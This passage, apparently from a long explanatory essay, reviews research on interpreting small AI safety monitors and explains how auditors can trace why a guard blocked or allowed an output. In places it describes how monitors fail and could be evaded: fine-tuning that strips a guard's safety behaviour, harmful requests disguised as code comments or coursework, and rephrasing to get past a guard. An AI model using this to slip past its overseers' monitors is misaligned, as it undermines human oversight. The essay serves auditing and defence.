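Ermellino and colleagues tried to show that their directions play a causal role, but their result follows from the arithmetic of a linear classifier. They took activations that the classifier had correctly labelled unsafe, shifted them along its direction, and ran the same classifier again. Nearly all became "safe", while shifts in random directions had almost no effect. A linear classifier computes w·x + b, where x is the activation and w and b are learned. Moving x a distance α against w lowers the score by α‖w‖, so a large enough shift will always reverse the verdict. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, so moving x along it barely changes the score. The test would give the same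 result for a property that the underlying model never used, and it doesn't show which features of the text had raised the score.

A monitor can also contain information that its verdicts don't reflect. Llama Guard 3 1B scored 0.65 on the harmful-content test used by Sawtell and colleagues, but a linear classifier reading its seventh layer scored 0.96. The guard may have represented the difference between safe and unsafe texts without making full use of it. But the classifier had advantages, since it learned from the same kind of examples as those in the test and could have picked up the difference in style between the two collections.

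### Guards that may rely on a few directions

Training for a narrow task could concentrate a monitor's safety information in a few directions, making that information easier to find. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens in purpose-built monitors and makes them fragile. They fine-tuned three monitors on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples, then gave each 20 harmful prompts and searched the replies for refusal words.

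After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian, which has 2 billion parameters, went from refusing 17 prompts to refusing none, and the gap between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts nearly disappeared. WildGuard went from 7 refusals to 1, while Llama Guard rose from 1 to 3. Refusal counts are a crude measure because guards normally output labels. Even before fine-tuning, 18 of Llama Guard's 20 replies counted as neither refusing nor complying. A larger test of WildGuard provides better evidence of damage. In that test, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

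The evidence for concentration is weaker. For each layer they examined, the researchers picked 32 directions that captured most of the differences between prompts. In the final layer, 77% of the change in Granite Guardian lay along these directions, compared with 65% for WildGuard and 51% for Llama Guard. For the latter two models, which have a width of 4,096, 32 random directions would capture only about 9%. But the researchers chose the number 32 themselves, and they had only 58 distinct prompts. After they removed each group's average, the prompts' activations could differ in at most 57 directions, and a sample that small will look concentrated in any model. Granite Guardian's replies also became incoherent, so fine-tuning may have damaged the whole model and not just its safety features.

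WildGuard is the more useful case for an auditor. After fine-tuning, its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better by one measure (1.01, up from 0.97), even though the model refused far fewer prompts. Hossain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupted how the model turned those activations into a decision. An auditor who checked only whether the activations still separated the two kinds of prompt would have missed the failure.

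### Rare harms

A monitor may see almost no training examples of some serious harms, such as releasing a gas through a building's ventilation. It could give such a harm its own direction, make it share one, or drop it. In the toy model, rarity favours sharing. Suppose a very rare feature has to share one dimension with a common feature that is active with probability p. Sharing then gives a lower loss than dropping the rare feature when

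p < 2Iᵣ / (Iᵣ + I꜀)

Iᵣ and I꜀ are the importances of the rare and common features. The rare feature's frequency cancels out. If both features are equally important, sharing is always better. If the rare one is a tenth as important as the common one, sharing is better when the common feature is active less than 18% of the time.

But rarity does reduce the benefit of storing the feature at all. A harm that appears in one training text in 100,000 barely affects the average loss, so a short training run might never produce a feature for it, and weight decay might erase one that the monitor had inherited. Unless developers account for severity, a wrong verdict about nerve gas counts the same in training as one about a mild insult.

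A monitor without the feature might still block the request because it detects "wants to hurt people". The explanation would then be faithful but wouldn't mention gas. If the feature shares a direction, the verdict could depend on what else the text contains, so rephrasing the request might get it through.

Borobia and colleagues' results seem to count against the idea that compression removes rare features first. When they deleted the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of SAE features had a close match in the pruned model, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. The pattern was similar in all three general models.

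Rare candidate features may have matched because both SAEs started from the same point. SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points shared less than 4% of their features, while SAEs trained on the original and lightly pruned models often shared more than half. The second comparison appears to have used the same starting point for both SAEs. Training mainly adjusts a candidate feature when it is active, so rare ones would stay closer to that shared starting point. The researchers also measured rarity on 300,000 tokens of ordinary text, or about 1,200 passages, where a harm that appears once in 100,000 texts probably wouldn't appear at all. Features that survived pruning had no more effect on the original models' outputs than features that didn't.

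The direct evidence from monitors is about accuracy. On WildGuardMix, Lee and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard corrected the 1-billion-parameter version's mistakes on 5.09% of the examples. Using the larger guard only for those examples would raise F1 to 0.81, well above what either guard scores alone. The small guard must therefore be right about some texts that the large one gets wrong.

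These errors don't show that superposition is the cause. In the *Hitman* example, the small guard may have no feature for fiction, one that overlaps with others, or a clear one that its last layer doesn't use. The large guard has twice as many layers and twice the width, so it may do better because it has more steps in which to combine "body" with "game".

Lee and colleagues also trained a small network to predict, from the small guard's final vector, which texts needed the large one. Its F1 score on WildGuardMix was 0.54, compared with 0.29 for a rule that sent texts to the large guard whenever the small one was unsure. The small guard's activations therefore contain some information about which texts it misclassifies, which suggests that it hasn't discarded everything relevant. But the network may only have learned to recognise the kinds of text that the small guard often gets wrong. Among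 the attacks they analysed, it most often chose the large guard for harmful requests that used persuasion.

### Familiar and unfamiliar texts

Features that never appear together can overlap without causing errors. Suppose a monitor stores "names a toxic gas" and "written as computer code" in opposite directions. Chemistry students don't ask their questions in code, so the monitor detects both features correctly, and an auditor who studies only those questions will find nothing wrong. But if somebody hides a request for poison gas in the comments of a Python script, both features are active and cancel out, so the monitor detects neither.

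Unfamiliar texts can also activate more features at once. Suppose an ordinary question activates 10 features in a monitor 384 dimensions wide. If the features' directions are random, an absent feature would read above 0.5 about 0.1% of the time. If a text that mixes chemistry, code and a second language activates 50 features, the chance rises to about 8%.

Fine-tuning can correct interference only where it affects verdicts on the training texts. If a feature inherited from the general model is inactive on all of those texts, its overlap with "toxic gas" causes no errors for training to correct. Inherited features could therefore interfere most on texts that developers didn't think to include.

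An auditor's explanations can be faithful for every chemistry question and still fail to describe what the monitor does on other texts. Such explanations are enough for the student's appeal, and might be enough for an operator whose monitor only receives homework questions. They aren't enough for a public chatbot, because people trying to get past the monitor will write unusual texts. Developers can expose more of the interference by training on a wider range of disguises and languages, but then the monitor has more features to learn and its task is less narrow.

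## What can an auditor learn about why one output was allowed or blocked?

To explain a single verdict, an auditor can start at the monitor's last layer, where the arithmetic is simple, and work backwards. They don't need to know how the monitor handles every language or every way of disguising harmful content.

### Adding up one score

If the last layer is linear, the score for a text is

score = w·h + b

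Here h is the vector that represents the text, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Suppose the monitor blocks any text that scores above 0.

To find out what h contains, the auditor can use an SAE. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used SAEs to split the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a general language model, into a constant vector c plus a sum of feature directions. Each direction dᵢ is multiplied by fᵢ, the strength of that feature in the text. The sum never matches the activations exactly, so there is also a remainder, r:

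h = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ + r

Putting this into the formula for the score gives

score = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·r + (w·c + b)

Each feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ), and the part in brackets is the same for every text.

Suppose a chatbot writes a school worksheet about chlorine gas in the First World War, and the monitor blocks it. The auditor gets these invented figures:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
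| "Weapon instructions" | +0.9 |
| "Chemistry lesson" | −0.6 |
| Forty unrelated features, 0.02 each | +0.8 |
| Remainder | +0.3 |
| Constant | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.4 |

The detection of weapon instructions only partly explains why the monitor blocked the worksheet. The two named features and the constant add up to −0.7, so on their own they would have let it through. The forty small contributions come from features such as "numbered list" and "British spelling". Removing any one of them would lower the score only to 0.38, leaving the verdict unchanged, but removing all forty would lower it to −0.4 and reverse the verdict. Removing "weapon instructions" would also reverse it, while removing the remainder would not.

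An honest auditor would report that the monitor detected what looked like weapon instructions, but that this wasn't enough to block the output. Forty weak features with no clear connection to safety raised the score enough for a block, and another 0.3 of the score came from activity that the auditor couldn't name.

The auditor can at least measure the unnamed part exactly, by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from h. This remainder may be large. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to 35% in the remainder. The remainder could easily include something the monitor relies on, because SAE training rewards close reproduction with few active features, whether or not those features matter to a verdict. If it pointed in a random direction instead, it would hardly affect the score.

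### Interference or an error in the tool?

The forty small contributions could be interference. In a narrow monitor, the direction for "numbered list" may point slightly along w because there are too few dimensions to keep the two apart. Every numbered list would then raise the score a little, and the worksheet's format really would have helped get it blocked.

The SAE could also have divided up the activity wrongly. Perhaps the monitor has one feature for "describes a chemical attack", and the SAE, which has no matching feature, spread it across forty others that each resemble it slightly. The total of 0.8 would still be correct, but the list of forty features would be misleading. The monitor would have raised its score for a sensible reason, which an auditor would miss by blaming the listed features.

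The remainder is also an error in the SAE. The monitor classified the output using all of h, so the auditor shouldn't dismiss the remainder as noise.

Editing the worksheet can help the auditor tell these possibilities apart. If interference is the cause, removing the numbering and changing the spelling should each lower the score by about 0.02. If those edits have no effect, but deleting the paragraph about the attack turns off most of the forty features, the SAE probably split up a single feature.

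Training a second SAE is of limited use. SAEs trained from different random starting points can share very few features, so the original forty would probably not reappear even if they were real. Subtracting a feature from h and recalculating the score doesn't help either, because the result follows from the arithmetic, as it did in Ermellino and colleagues' test. The auditor can learn something only by changing the text, or by changing an earlier layer and letting the rest of the monitor run.

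### Which words mattered

Word attribution gives each word in the text a share of the responsibility for the verdict. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and checks whether the verdict changes, but this can miss words when any one of them is enough to cause the verdict. Suppose the bleach question contains both "toxic" and "dangerous", and either word is enough for the monitor to block it. Deleting one word leaves the other, so the question is still blocked and both words appear irrelevant.

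Shapley values avoid this problem. They average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to the text. Whichever of "toxic" and "dangerous" is added first triggers the block, so each gets half the credit. SHAP, a common tool, approximates these values because an exact calculation would need a verdict for every combination of words.

LIME, another common tool, tests a random sample of altered texts and fits a simple model that gives each word one weight. Islam and Surdeanu used 1,500 altered versions of each prompt, which would cover about 0.6% of the possible word combinations for the bleach question. Because each word gets only one weight, LIME also can't show that "toxic" matters only when the text also contains "how much".

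LEG, their own monitor, predicts its explanation instead. One linear layer produces the verdict and another labels each token safe or unsafe. Both layers take input from the same encoder, but they have separate weights and the labels don't feed into the verdict, so nothing in the design forces the labels and the verdict to agree.

Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG on word labels from GPT-4o-mini. They asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one of the two questions always assumed the wrong verdict. If GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict both times, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, those words were "hack" and "steal personal data".

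On AEGIS2.0, the largest LEG scored 79.6 for agreement with GPT-4o-mini's choice of words, compared with 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME, both applied to a similar monitor without the word labels. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that SHAP and LIME are less effective, but LEG had learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's choices, while SHAP and LIME are meant to measure what changed the monitor's output. They may have scored poorly partly because the monitor relied on words that no sensible reader would choose, which an auditor would need to know.

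The masking test described earlier, in which LEG's accuracy fell when the researchers hid the words it had marked, is better evidence that those words caused its verdicts. But Islam and Surdeanu don't report what happens when they mask the same number of random words, or test whether a different monitor does just as badly on the masked prompts. If the word "kill" is hidden in "How to kill someone?", any monitor may fail to flag the prompt. LEG's accuracy could therefore fall because the marked words matter to the prompt's meaning, even if they weren't the words that mattered most to its verdict.

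Overlap between features makes word attribution harder to interpret, even when it is accurate. "Ammonia" might raise the score because the monitor has learned to associate ammonia with danger, or because the word's direction happens to overlap with the direction for "intends harm". Attribution assigns the word the same share of the score in both cases.

### Which features were active

SAE features could distinguish these two explanations, and researchers have begun to apply them to actual monitors. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to turn the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which judges finished texts, into a guard that can interrupt a chatbot as it writes. Their abstract describes reusing public SAEs from the underlying general model, but their account of the experiments says they trained one on the guard itself.

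For each candidate feature, they took its highest activation in each text and compared safe with unsafe texts:

sⱼ = (average on unsafe texts − average on safe texts) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

NExT-Guard typically used the 32 features with the highest values. At every token, it multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's sⱼ, adds up the results and stops the chatbot if the total is above a threshold.

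This method averaged an F1 score of 90.8 on three sets of prompts, compared with 84.4 for the original guard. On three sets of responses, it averaged 84.3 against 77.7. An auditor can also break down a NExT-Guard score completely, because it is the sum of 32 contributions.

However, that breakdown explains NExT-Guard's verdict, not that of the original guard, Qwen3Guard. On SafeRLHF, a set of labelled responses, NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard scored 63.2, so the two must disagree about many texts. If Qwen3Guard blocked the worksheet, the 32 features might have played little part in its decision.

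Fang and colleagues chose the features because they correlated with harmful texts. They don't report removing a feature to see whether the guard's verdict changed. They also applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a general model not trained as a guard, and got F1 scores of about 80 to 85 from its middle and late layers. That model doesn't issue safety verdicts, so its features can't cause them.

The NExT-Guard paper also describes the features as faithful, based on examples where they were active on the dangerous part of a text and inactive elsewhere. In a larger check, people marked where the unsafe content began in 300 responses, and NExT-Guard tended to step in at about the same point. Both results suggest that its features respond to what people consider harmful, but they don't show why the original guard reached its verdict.

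### Features the SAE misses

An auditor can name a feature only if the SAE has a candidate for it. Templeton and colleagues describe their own set as incomplete, even though their largest SAE had about 34 million candidates. About 65% of those were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. They also found that rarer concepts need a larger SAE, so an SAE is most likely to lack candidates for unusual subjects, including rare methods of harm.

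Finding a candidate feature isn't enough if it activates on only some texts about its subject. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this problem in Gemma 2 2B, a general language model. They collected 15 examples that activated a feature, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated it.

Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. In a sample of the texts that failed to activate a feature, people rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so the failed texts were not obviously worse examples.

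Those 82 features are only 6% of the total, but the test left out the features that should worry an auditor most. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens of ordinary text, and any that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they had sampled. A feature for releasing gas through a ventilation system would almost certainly have been too rare to include.

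One known cause of these failures is absorption. An SAE is trained to use few features at a time, so a general feature such as "maths" may be inactive when a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. In a monitor, the candidate feature for "weapon instructions" might be inactive on a text about chlorine because a feature for "chlorine as a weapon" is active instead. An auditor who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the monitor had missed the danger.

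A larger SAE can include rarer concepts, but Tian and colleagues found that features in larger SAEs were less reliable on average.

### Reasons a monitor writes out

A written rationale is the easiest kind of explanation to read. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkGuard, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, to produce one. ThinkGuard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", then any categories of harm, and finally a critique that justifies the label.

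ThinkGuard writes its critique after the label, so the critique can't have caused the label. It might still describe the cause correctly, but the training does little to encourage that. Wen and colleagues gave larger models the correct label for each text, asked them to explain it, and trained ThinkGuard on the labels and explanations. ThinkGuard therefore learned to write a good case for a given label, and if it wrongly blocks the worksheet, it will probably defend that decision just as well.

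Training on critiques seemed to improve the verdicts. ThinkGuard averaged an F1 score of 74.8 across four test sets, compared with 72.3 for a version trained only on labels. Wen and colleagues present this as evidence of better reasoning about safety, but F1 measures only how well the verdicts match the correct labels. Training on explanations can improve a monitor's verdicts without making it able to explain them.

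*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the reasoning matters. Its monitor, LR-GUARD, learned from an older one that writes out the best harmless reading of a prompt, then the best harmful reading, and then a comparison of the two. LR-GUARD replaces this writing with 32 special tokens added to the prompt, divided among the three stages, and reaches its verdict from the activations at those tokens. If somebody asks for the reasoning, a separate set of weights turns the activations into text.

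LR-GUARD takes about half a second per prompt to give a verdict, or 2.8 seconds with written reasoning, while the older monitor takes nearly ten seconds. But LR-GUARD writes its reasoning after the verdict, and it learned to write it by copying the older monitor's reasoning about the same prompts. Even a perfect copy would explain how the older monitor reached its verdict, which may differ from how LR-GUARD reached its own.

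One person checked 100 of these reconstructions. All three stages kept the older monitor's meaning in 72 cases, and the conclusion matched LR-GUARD's own verdict in 85. In the other 15, an auditor would have had a rationale that didn't support LR-GUARD's decision.

Islam and colleagues also tested causation by replacing the activations at the 32 special tokens with those from another prompt. When that prompt had the opposite label, LR-GUARD generally became less confident in the correct answer, so it uses the activations at these tokens to reach its verdict.

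When the two prompts had the same label, however, the swap made LR-GUARD more confident on average. This may be partly because the replacement activations came only from prompts that it had classified correctly. Even so, if activations from an unrelated harmful prompt work at least as well as the original ones, the activations may carry little more than a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe". The written reasoning discusses the prompt in detail, but the swap doesn't show that those details affected the verdict.

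Some monitors, such as NVIDIA's in its reasoning mode, write their reasoning before giving a verdict, so the reasoning can influence the verdict. An auditor can test whether it does by changing the written reasoning, for example by replacing "the user is a student" with "the user wants to hurt someone", and then letting the monitor continue. If the verdict stays the same, that part of the reasoning probably wasn't the cause.

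A written rationale does not show overlap. A monitor that blocked the worksheet because of forty small contributions would still produce a few clear sentences about weapons.

### Changing the text

An auditor can test a supposed cause of the decision by changing it and running the monitor again. This works on any monitor and doesn't require access to its internals, but it is difficult to change one thing without changing others.

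Changing two properties separately and together shows whether they depend on each other. Suppose the bleach question scores 0.62 on a monitor with a threshold of 0.5, and the auditor tries four versions:

| Wording | Asks how much is dangerous | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic gas" | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| "Gas" | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Removing the request for a quantity lowers the score by 0.21 if the question mentions a toxic gas, but by only 0.05 if it doesn't. The monitor would allow the question if either the request or the mention of the gas were removed. Telling the student that the question was blocked because it asked for a quantity would be true, but it would be more accurate to say it was blocked because it combined that request with a mention of a toxic gas.

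Overlap between features makes a single edit an unreliable way to find out what caused a score. Deleting the half-sentence that requests a quantity also changes the text's length, rhythm and grammar, and each of these changes may slightly affect the score. If many small effects happen to move the score in the same direction, the auditor will attribute their combined effect to the missing request.

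To guard against this, the auditor can write several versions of each question and include edits that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "give off" with "release". If harmless rewording typically moves the score by about 0.1, then with 16 versions of each question, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.035. A drop of 0.21 would be clear, but a drop of 0.05 could easily be due to the wording.

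An auditor can test variations of a text on a small monitor with little compute, but the results apply only to the texts they tried. These tests can show that asking for a quantity affected the decision, but not whether the monitor has a feature for quantities or reacts to "how much" for some other reason. Auditors can use SAE features and highlighted words to find ideas to test, though neither is reliable enough to be the final explanation.

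### Convincing explanations and causal ones

All four of these monitors produce explanations that a reviewer could find convincing, but the evidence that the explanations are causal is much thinner.

| Monitor | Explanation | Evidence that it seems reasonable | Evidence that it names the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | Highlighted words | Moderate agreement with a person's choices | Accuracy falls when researchers mask the words, but there is no comparison with random words |
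| NExT-Guard | 32 SAE features | It steps in at about the point people consider unsafe | The features determine its own score, but researchers didn't test their effect on the original guard |
| ThinkGuard | Critique written after the label | Larger models wrote the critiques it learned from | The published accuracy scores don't test this |
| LR-GUARD | Unsafe phrases and reconstructed reasoning | 72 of 100 reconstructions kept the older monitor's meaning | Swapping activations affects the verdict, but doesn't test the written details |

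The agreement figure for LEG comes from one person, who marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of three test sets. The largest LEG scored between 50 and 66 at matching those words. Even perfect agreement would show only that LEG highlights the words a person would. If a monitor blocked the worksheet because of its formatting, a faithful explanation would look absurd, and a reviewer might well prefer a false explanation about weapons.

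LEG, ThinkGuard and LR-GUARD all learned their explanations from examples written by larger models. This makes the explanations read well but also makes bad reasons harder to spot. Explanations that are sometimes strange may therefore be more useful to an auditor than ones that always sound sensible.

### False alarms from trigger words

A monitor that reacts to single words will block harmless texts that contain them. XSTest, a public test set, includes harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Islam and Surdeanu used it to measure how often LEG raised false alarms after training on different data:

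| Training data | LEG, 86 million parameters | LEG, 304 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 40.0% | 22.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| ToxicChat | 6.8% | 11.2% |

The larger version did better with two of the three training sets, but the choice of data mattered much more than size. An 8-billion-parameter monitor isn't necessarily less prone to this problem either. LR-GUARD, also trained on WildGuardMix, raised false alarms on 4.0% of the harmless prompts, more than the 304-million-parameter LEG. Fang and colleagues also give examples of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard blocking harmless text because of isolated keywords.

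Teaching LEG to highlight words may have reduced its false alarms. LEG raised fewer than an otherwise similar monitor without the word labels in four of the six comparisons, the same number in one and slightly more in the other. However, XSTest has no word labels, so Islam and Surdeanu couldn't check LEG's highlighting on the prompts where trigger words are most likely to mislead it.

False alarms are among the easiest verdicts to explain. If a monitor blocks "How to kill a Python process?" but allows the same question with "stop" in place of "kill", the word "kill" triggered the block. Testing a few more prompts can suggest why. If the monitor also blocks "kill the lights" and "kill some time", it has probably learned to react to the word regardless of context. If it allows those but blocks harmless questions about Python that don't contain "kill", two unrelated features may overlap. The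 operator would need different training examples to fix each problem.

### Why allowed texts are harder to explain

When a monitor allows a harmful text, the auditor has to find out why the score was too low to block it, and there can be several reasons.

In the earlier case, a user got help gassing someone by presenting the request as coursework. The monitor may have a feature for "wants to poison someone" that this wording didn't activate. The feature may have been active but outweighed by a "sounds like coursework" feature, or cancelled by another feature that overlaps with it. Or the monitor may never have learned the feature, which is more likely for harms that are rare in its training data.

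An example with invented numbers shows how the auditor might tell these apart. Suppose the "wants to poison someone" feature contributes +0.9, "sounds like coursework" −0.9, smaller features +0.2 and the constant −1.0. The total is −0.8, so the monitor allows the text. Without the coursework feature, the total would be +0.1 and the monitor would block it. But if the poison feature is inactive or doesn't exist, the total is −1.7, and removing the coursework feature raises it only to −0.8, so the monitor would still allow the text.

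The auditor has to remove the coursework feature inside the monitor for this test to work. If they instead rewrite the request without mentioning coursework, the new wording might also activate a poison feature that was inactive before. The monitor would then block the text, but the auditor couldn't tell which change caused the block.

The auditor can try a blunt version of the request to check whether the monitor has a poisoning feature that stayed inactive or never learned one. If an SAE candidate for poisoning becomes active, the monitor probably has the feature, but the disguised request failed to activate it. If no candidate becomes active, the monitor may still have a poisoning feature that the SAE didn't capture. A block wouldn't show that the monitor has the feature either, since it might have been responding to a general wish to hurt people. The auditor would have to compare many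 requests about poisoning with similar ones about other kinds of harm.

Word attribution is also less helpful for explaining why a question was allowed. To explain a block on an 18-word question, the auditor can delete one word at a time, which takes 18 runs. To find out what would have made the monitor block an allowed question, they would have to add words instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 19 places to put them, there are 950,000 ways to add a single word. Most additions that trigger a block would also change what the question means, so they wouldn't reveal what the monitor had missed in the original.

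The explanations that some monitors provide are little help to an auditor trying to understand a single verdict. LR-GUARD attaches the same explanation, "safe prompt", to everything it allows. In one set of results on WildGuardMix, it missed 13.4% of the harmful prompts, and each of those would have carried that explanation. An auditor can have LR-GUARD reconstruct its reasoning, but would then have to check whether that reasoning played any part in the verdict.

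NExT-Guard is simpler in one respect, because its 32 features can only raise the score. The auditor therefore knows that no feature for coursework offset the others in the final sum, though earlier layers may still have suppressed a relevant feature before the SAE could detect it. NExT-Guard blocks a response if even one token scores above the threshold, so explaining a block may require only the 32 feature values at that token. Explaining why a 500-token response was allowed involves 16,000 values, because every token had to stay below the threshold.

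If the monitor never learned about a particular harm, even a complete breakdown of the score would show only that nothing in the text raised it to the blocking threshold. The breakdown for a harmless text, such as a soup recipe, would show the same thing. Reviewers would have to work out for themselves what the monitor had missed, then test other examples of that harm to see how much else it had let through.

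## Would a different design make a monitor's decisions easier to read?

Developers make monitors small to save computation, which also makes their vectors narrow. But a monitor can have wide vectors and still need little computation if it uses vectors that the watched model has already computed. Other designs address the overlap directly, either by giving a network very few connections or by making it base its decisions on named concepts.

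### Reading the watched model's activations

A linear probe reuses activations that the chatbot computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues tested this approach on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The test prompts included ways of disguising requests that hadn't appeared in training, plus about 2,500 attacks that had got a harmful answer out of another model.

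The probes were compared with four standalone classifiers, which used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the watched model. At low false-alarm rates, the better probes caught more harmful prompts than the 2% classifier and fewer than the 9% one. The less demanding of these probes added about 0.1% to the compute needed to run the watched model. A copy of the watched model with only its last layer retrained did about as well as the 25% classifier and added about 4%. The 0.1% and 4% figures are illustrative, since the real ones depend on confidential details.

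On prompts like those in its training data, the copy with one retrained layer made larger errors than standalone classifiers that did equally well on unfamiliar test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it generalised better because it started from a larger model.

However, the attackers were trying to break other defences and didn't know about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues say that before anyone relies on the detectors, they need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them. Probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers, partly because they are built into the model under attack.

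The arithmetic of a probe's score is easy to follow. One of the better probes scores each token and keeps a running average:

sₜ = σ(w·hₜ)

Aₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5Aₜ₋₁

Here hₜ is the watched model's vector at token t, w contains the probe's weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The final score is the highest value the average reaches. Suppose the average is 0.1 just before "toxic gas" in the bleach question, "toxic" scores 0.7 and "gas" scores 0.9. The average rises to 0.4 and then to 0.65. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe blocks the question at "gas", which contributed 0.45 of the 0.65.

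This shows the auditor that the monitor would have blocked the question even without the student's request for a quantity. The average crossed the threshold before that request, and a token's vector can't reflect later words because chatbots process text from left to right. But the vector at "gas" does reflect the earlier words, including "bleach" and "ammonia", and the score doesn't show which of them mattered or what features they activated.

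To understand a probe's decisions, the auditor has to interpret the watched model. That model is wider than a small monitor, but the extra width doesn't guarantee that its features are easier to tell apart. A developer who has already trained SAEs on the watched model can reuse them to interpret the probe. Cunningham and colleagues point to earlier work in which SAE features rarely beat plain probes at detection but did help researchers find misleading patterns in training data.

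The probe also depends on the model it monitors. In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) attached a small nonlinear network to the last layer of several chat models and trained it on the same safety data each time. Its F1 score on SafeRLHF was 88.5 with Gemma 2 9B, but only 76.7 with Llama 3.1 8B. An operator who replaces the chatbot would therefore have to retrain the monitor, and couldn't assume that explanations of the old monitor still applied.

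ShieldHead performs well for the compute it uses. Running on Gemma 2 9B, it averaged 79.3 on prompts and 84.3 on responses, compared with 74.1 and 81.5 for Llama Guard 3. It takes 0.4 milliseconds per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model takes 48. But the add-on alone has about 90 million parameters, roughly 1.1% as many as Llama Guard, so it is as large as Meta's larger compact monitor.

ShieldHead also classifies every token as safe or unsafe, which could help an auditor find where a text became unsafe. Xuan and colleagues tested these classifications on 30 exchanges that two people had labelled, and reported an F1 score of 84.7. The labellers had marked every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe too, so 65% of all tokens were labelled unsafe. A monitor that classified every token as unsafe would have scored about 79, so ShieldHead's token classifications are only modest evidence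 of where a text became unsafe.

### A small network beside the large one

An adapter is a more elaborate add-on, a small network that runs alongside the watched model and can read its activations at every layer without changing them. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, built several for Qwen2.5 7B, a general chat model. "Disentangled" here means that the adapter has its own parameters, so developers can update it separately, but its features may still overlap.

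Their largest adapter was a shrunken copy of the watched model, with 25 million parameters and a sixteenth of the width. They also trained the same copy as a monitor with no connection to the watched model. The difference between the two shows what access to the wide vectors adds. The table gives each monitor's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random unsafe text above a random safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

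| Monitor | Added computation | ToxiGen (hate speech) | AEGIS2.0 (prompts) | BeaverTails (responses) | Summedits (false summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone, 25 million | Under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | Under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Adapter with small added layers | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Adapter with the shrunken copy | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
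| Standalone, 7 billion | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

On harmful prompts and responses, access to the watched model raised the small network's AUC by only 0.03. It helped far more with spotting summaries that contradict their source, where the small standalone monitor did little better than guessing. The 7-billion-parameter monitor did no better than the 25-million one on AEGIS2.0, so being small and narrow did not measurably hurt performance there. However, AUC covers every false-alarm rate, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it unreliable for the very low rates a deployed monitor needs, so these scores could miss important differences.

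The most accurate adapter is probably harder to explain than a probe. It has 25 million parameters, and features may overlap in its narrow vectors. It also takes input from every layer of a much larger model. An auditor could cut these connections one layer at a time to see which cut reverses the verdict, which would show where the deciding information entered but not what it was.

Krishna and colleagues also used a verdict to switch on a second adapter that steers the chatbot towards a safer reply, instead of blocking the text. The student might get a vague answer about bleach without learning that a monitor had affected it. To review that decision, someone would have to regenerate the reply with the second adapter switched off and compare the two.

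### Networks with very few connections

Probes and adapters don't remove the overlap in the models they read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to reduce it during training. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron can take input from every number in a vector, so the network can spread one concept over hundreds of those numbers. Gao and colleagues limited each neuron to a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Most of the models had 8 layers and a width of 2,048, and learned to predict Python code.

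The researchers then set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it could still do the task, and fixed the removed parts at their average activations. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that distinction to the end of the text.

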